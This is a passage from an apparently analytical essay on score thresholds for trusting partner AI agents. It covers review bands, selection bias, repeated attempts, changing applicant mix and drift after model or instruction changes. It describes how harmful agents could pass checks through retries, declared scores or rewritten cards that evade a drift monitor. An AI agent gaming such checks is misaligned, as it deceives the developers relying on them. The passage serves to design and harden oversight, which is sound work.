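If each review subtracts 0.7 from the total, the band runs from 3.5 to 30 percent. In the example, only the 125 pairs with scores between 0.70 and 0.79 fall within it. Reviewing them gains 120 and subtracts 87.5, which leaves 32.5, compared with 20 for accepting them all and 0 for rejecting them all. If each review subtracted more than 0.95, the band would disappear.

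The advantage of review depends on reviewers seeing more than the score. If they missed one of the five harmful pairs, the total would drop to 12.5, and the developer would do better to accept all 125 pairs without a review. Reviewers should therefore get the separate weights, the vetoes and a description of the task. They also have limited time. In a group of 100 agents, they would have to review about 620 pairs if the same share fell into the band.

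Scores in the middle band don't always require human review. AgentMesh gives agents with scores from 500 to 699 restricted communication instead of full access or none. A's developer could similarly let a partner in the middle band read and draft but not delete or make payments, which lowers *H* without requiring a more precise estimate of *p*.

### Selection and drift

A threshold that works in a study can become less reliable once developers use it. If access depends on the score, they have a reason to declare whatever will pass. Choosing the highest scorer also makes the score less reliable, even when everyone is honest. Suppose A's developer scores 20 possible partners who all have a true overlap of 0.80, and that measurement error typically moves a score by 0.05. The highest of the 20 scores will be about 0.89 on average, and that partner will look better than the others only because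 its error was the most favourable. The developer should measure the chosen partner again with new cases and rely on the second result.

Repeated attempts have a similar effect. In the example, a harmful pair has a 10 percent chance of passing. If an agent can make ten independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 65 percent. A protocol should therefore record failed attempts, link them to the developer as well as the agent, and treat each new attempt as further evidence instead of a fresh start.

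The mix of applicants can also change. If honest developers find the check tedious and leave while others keep applying, the share of harmful pairs might rise from 5 to 30 percent. Out of 1,000 pairs, the same threshold would then accept 30 harmful pairs and 560 harmless ones. Harmful pairs would make up 5.1 percent of those accepted, just above the 4.8 percent limit. The total value would fall to −40, so A would be better off working with nobody, even though the check would still catch the same share of harmful pairs.

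Even a sound decision can become outdated when a developer switches to a new model, harness or set of instructions, because the old score describes the previous agent. If such changes turned 2 percent of the harmless accepted pairs harmful each month, the harmful share would rise from 0.7 percent to 4.6 percent after two months and 6.5 percent after three. Retesting every two months would be just soon enough.

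Retesting after each known change is better than retesting only on a schedule, but it requires partners to report their changes. AAP has a function that looks for drift across an agent's recent traces. It compares the traces with the agent's own card, so it would miss a change if the developer rewrote the card and the agent followed the new one. A partner should therefore also check whether the card has changed. In AgentMesh, an agent can reuse the result of a successful check for 15 minutes by default, or request a fresh one. Microsoft designed that check to verify a partner's identity, permissions and trust score, so repeating it wouldn't reveal a change in the partner's values unless the change had already affected the score.

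To keep the threshold up to date, a developer needs results from pairs on both sides of it, as in a validation study. Ordinary use shows only how accepted pairs turned out, so a threshold that had become too strict would still appear to work well. Running a random sample of rejected pairs in a sandbox each month would show whether the threshold is rejecting compatible pairs.
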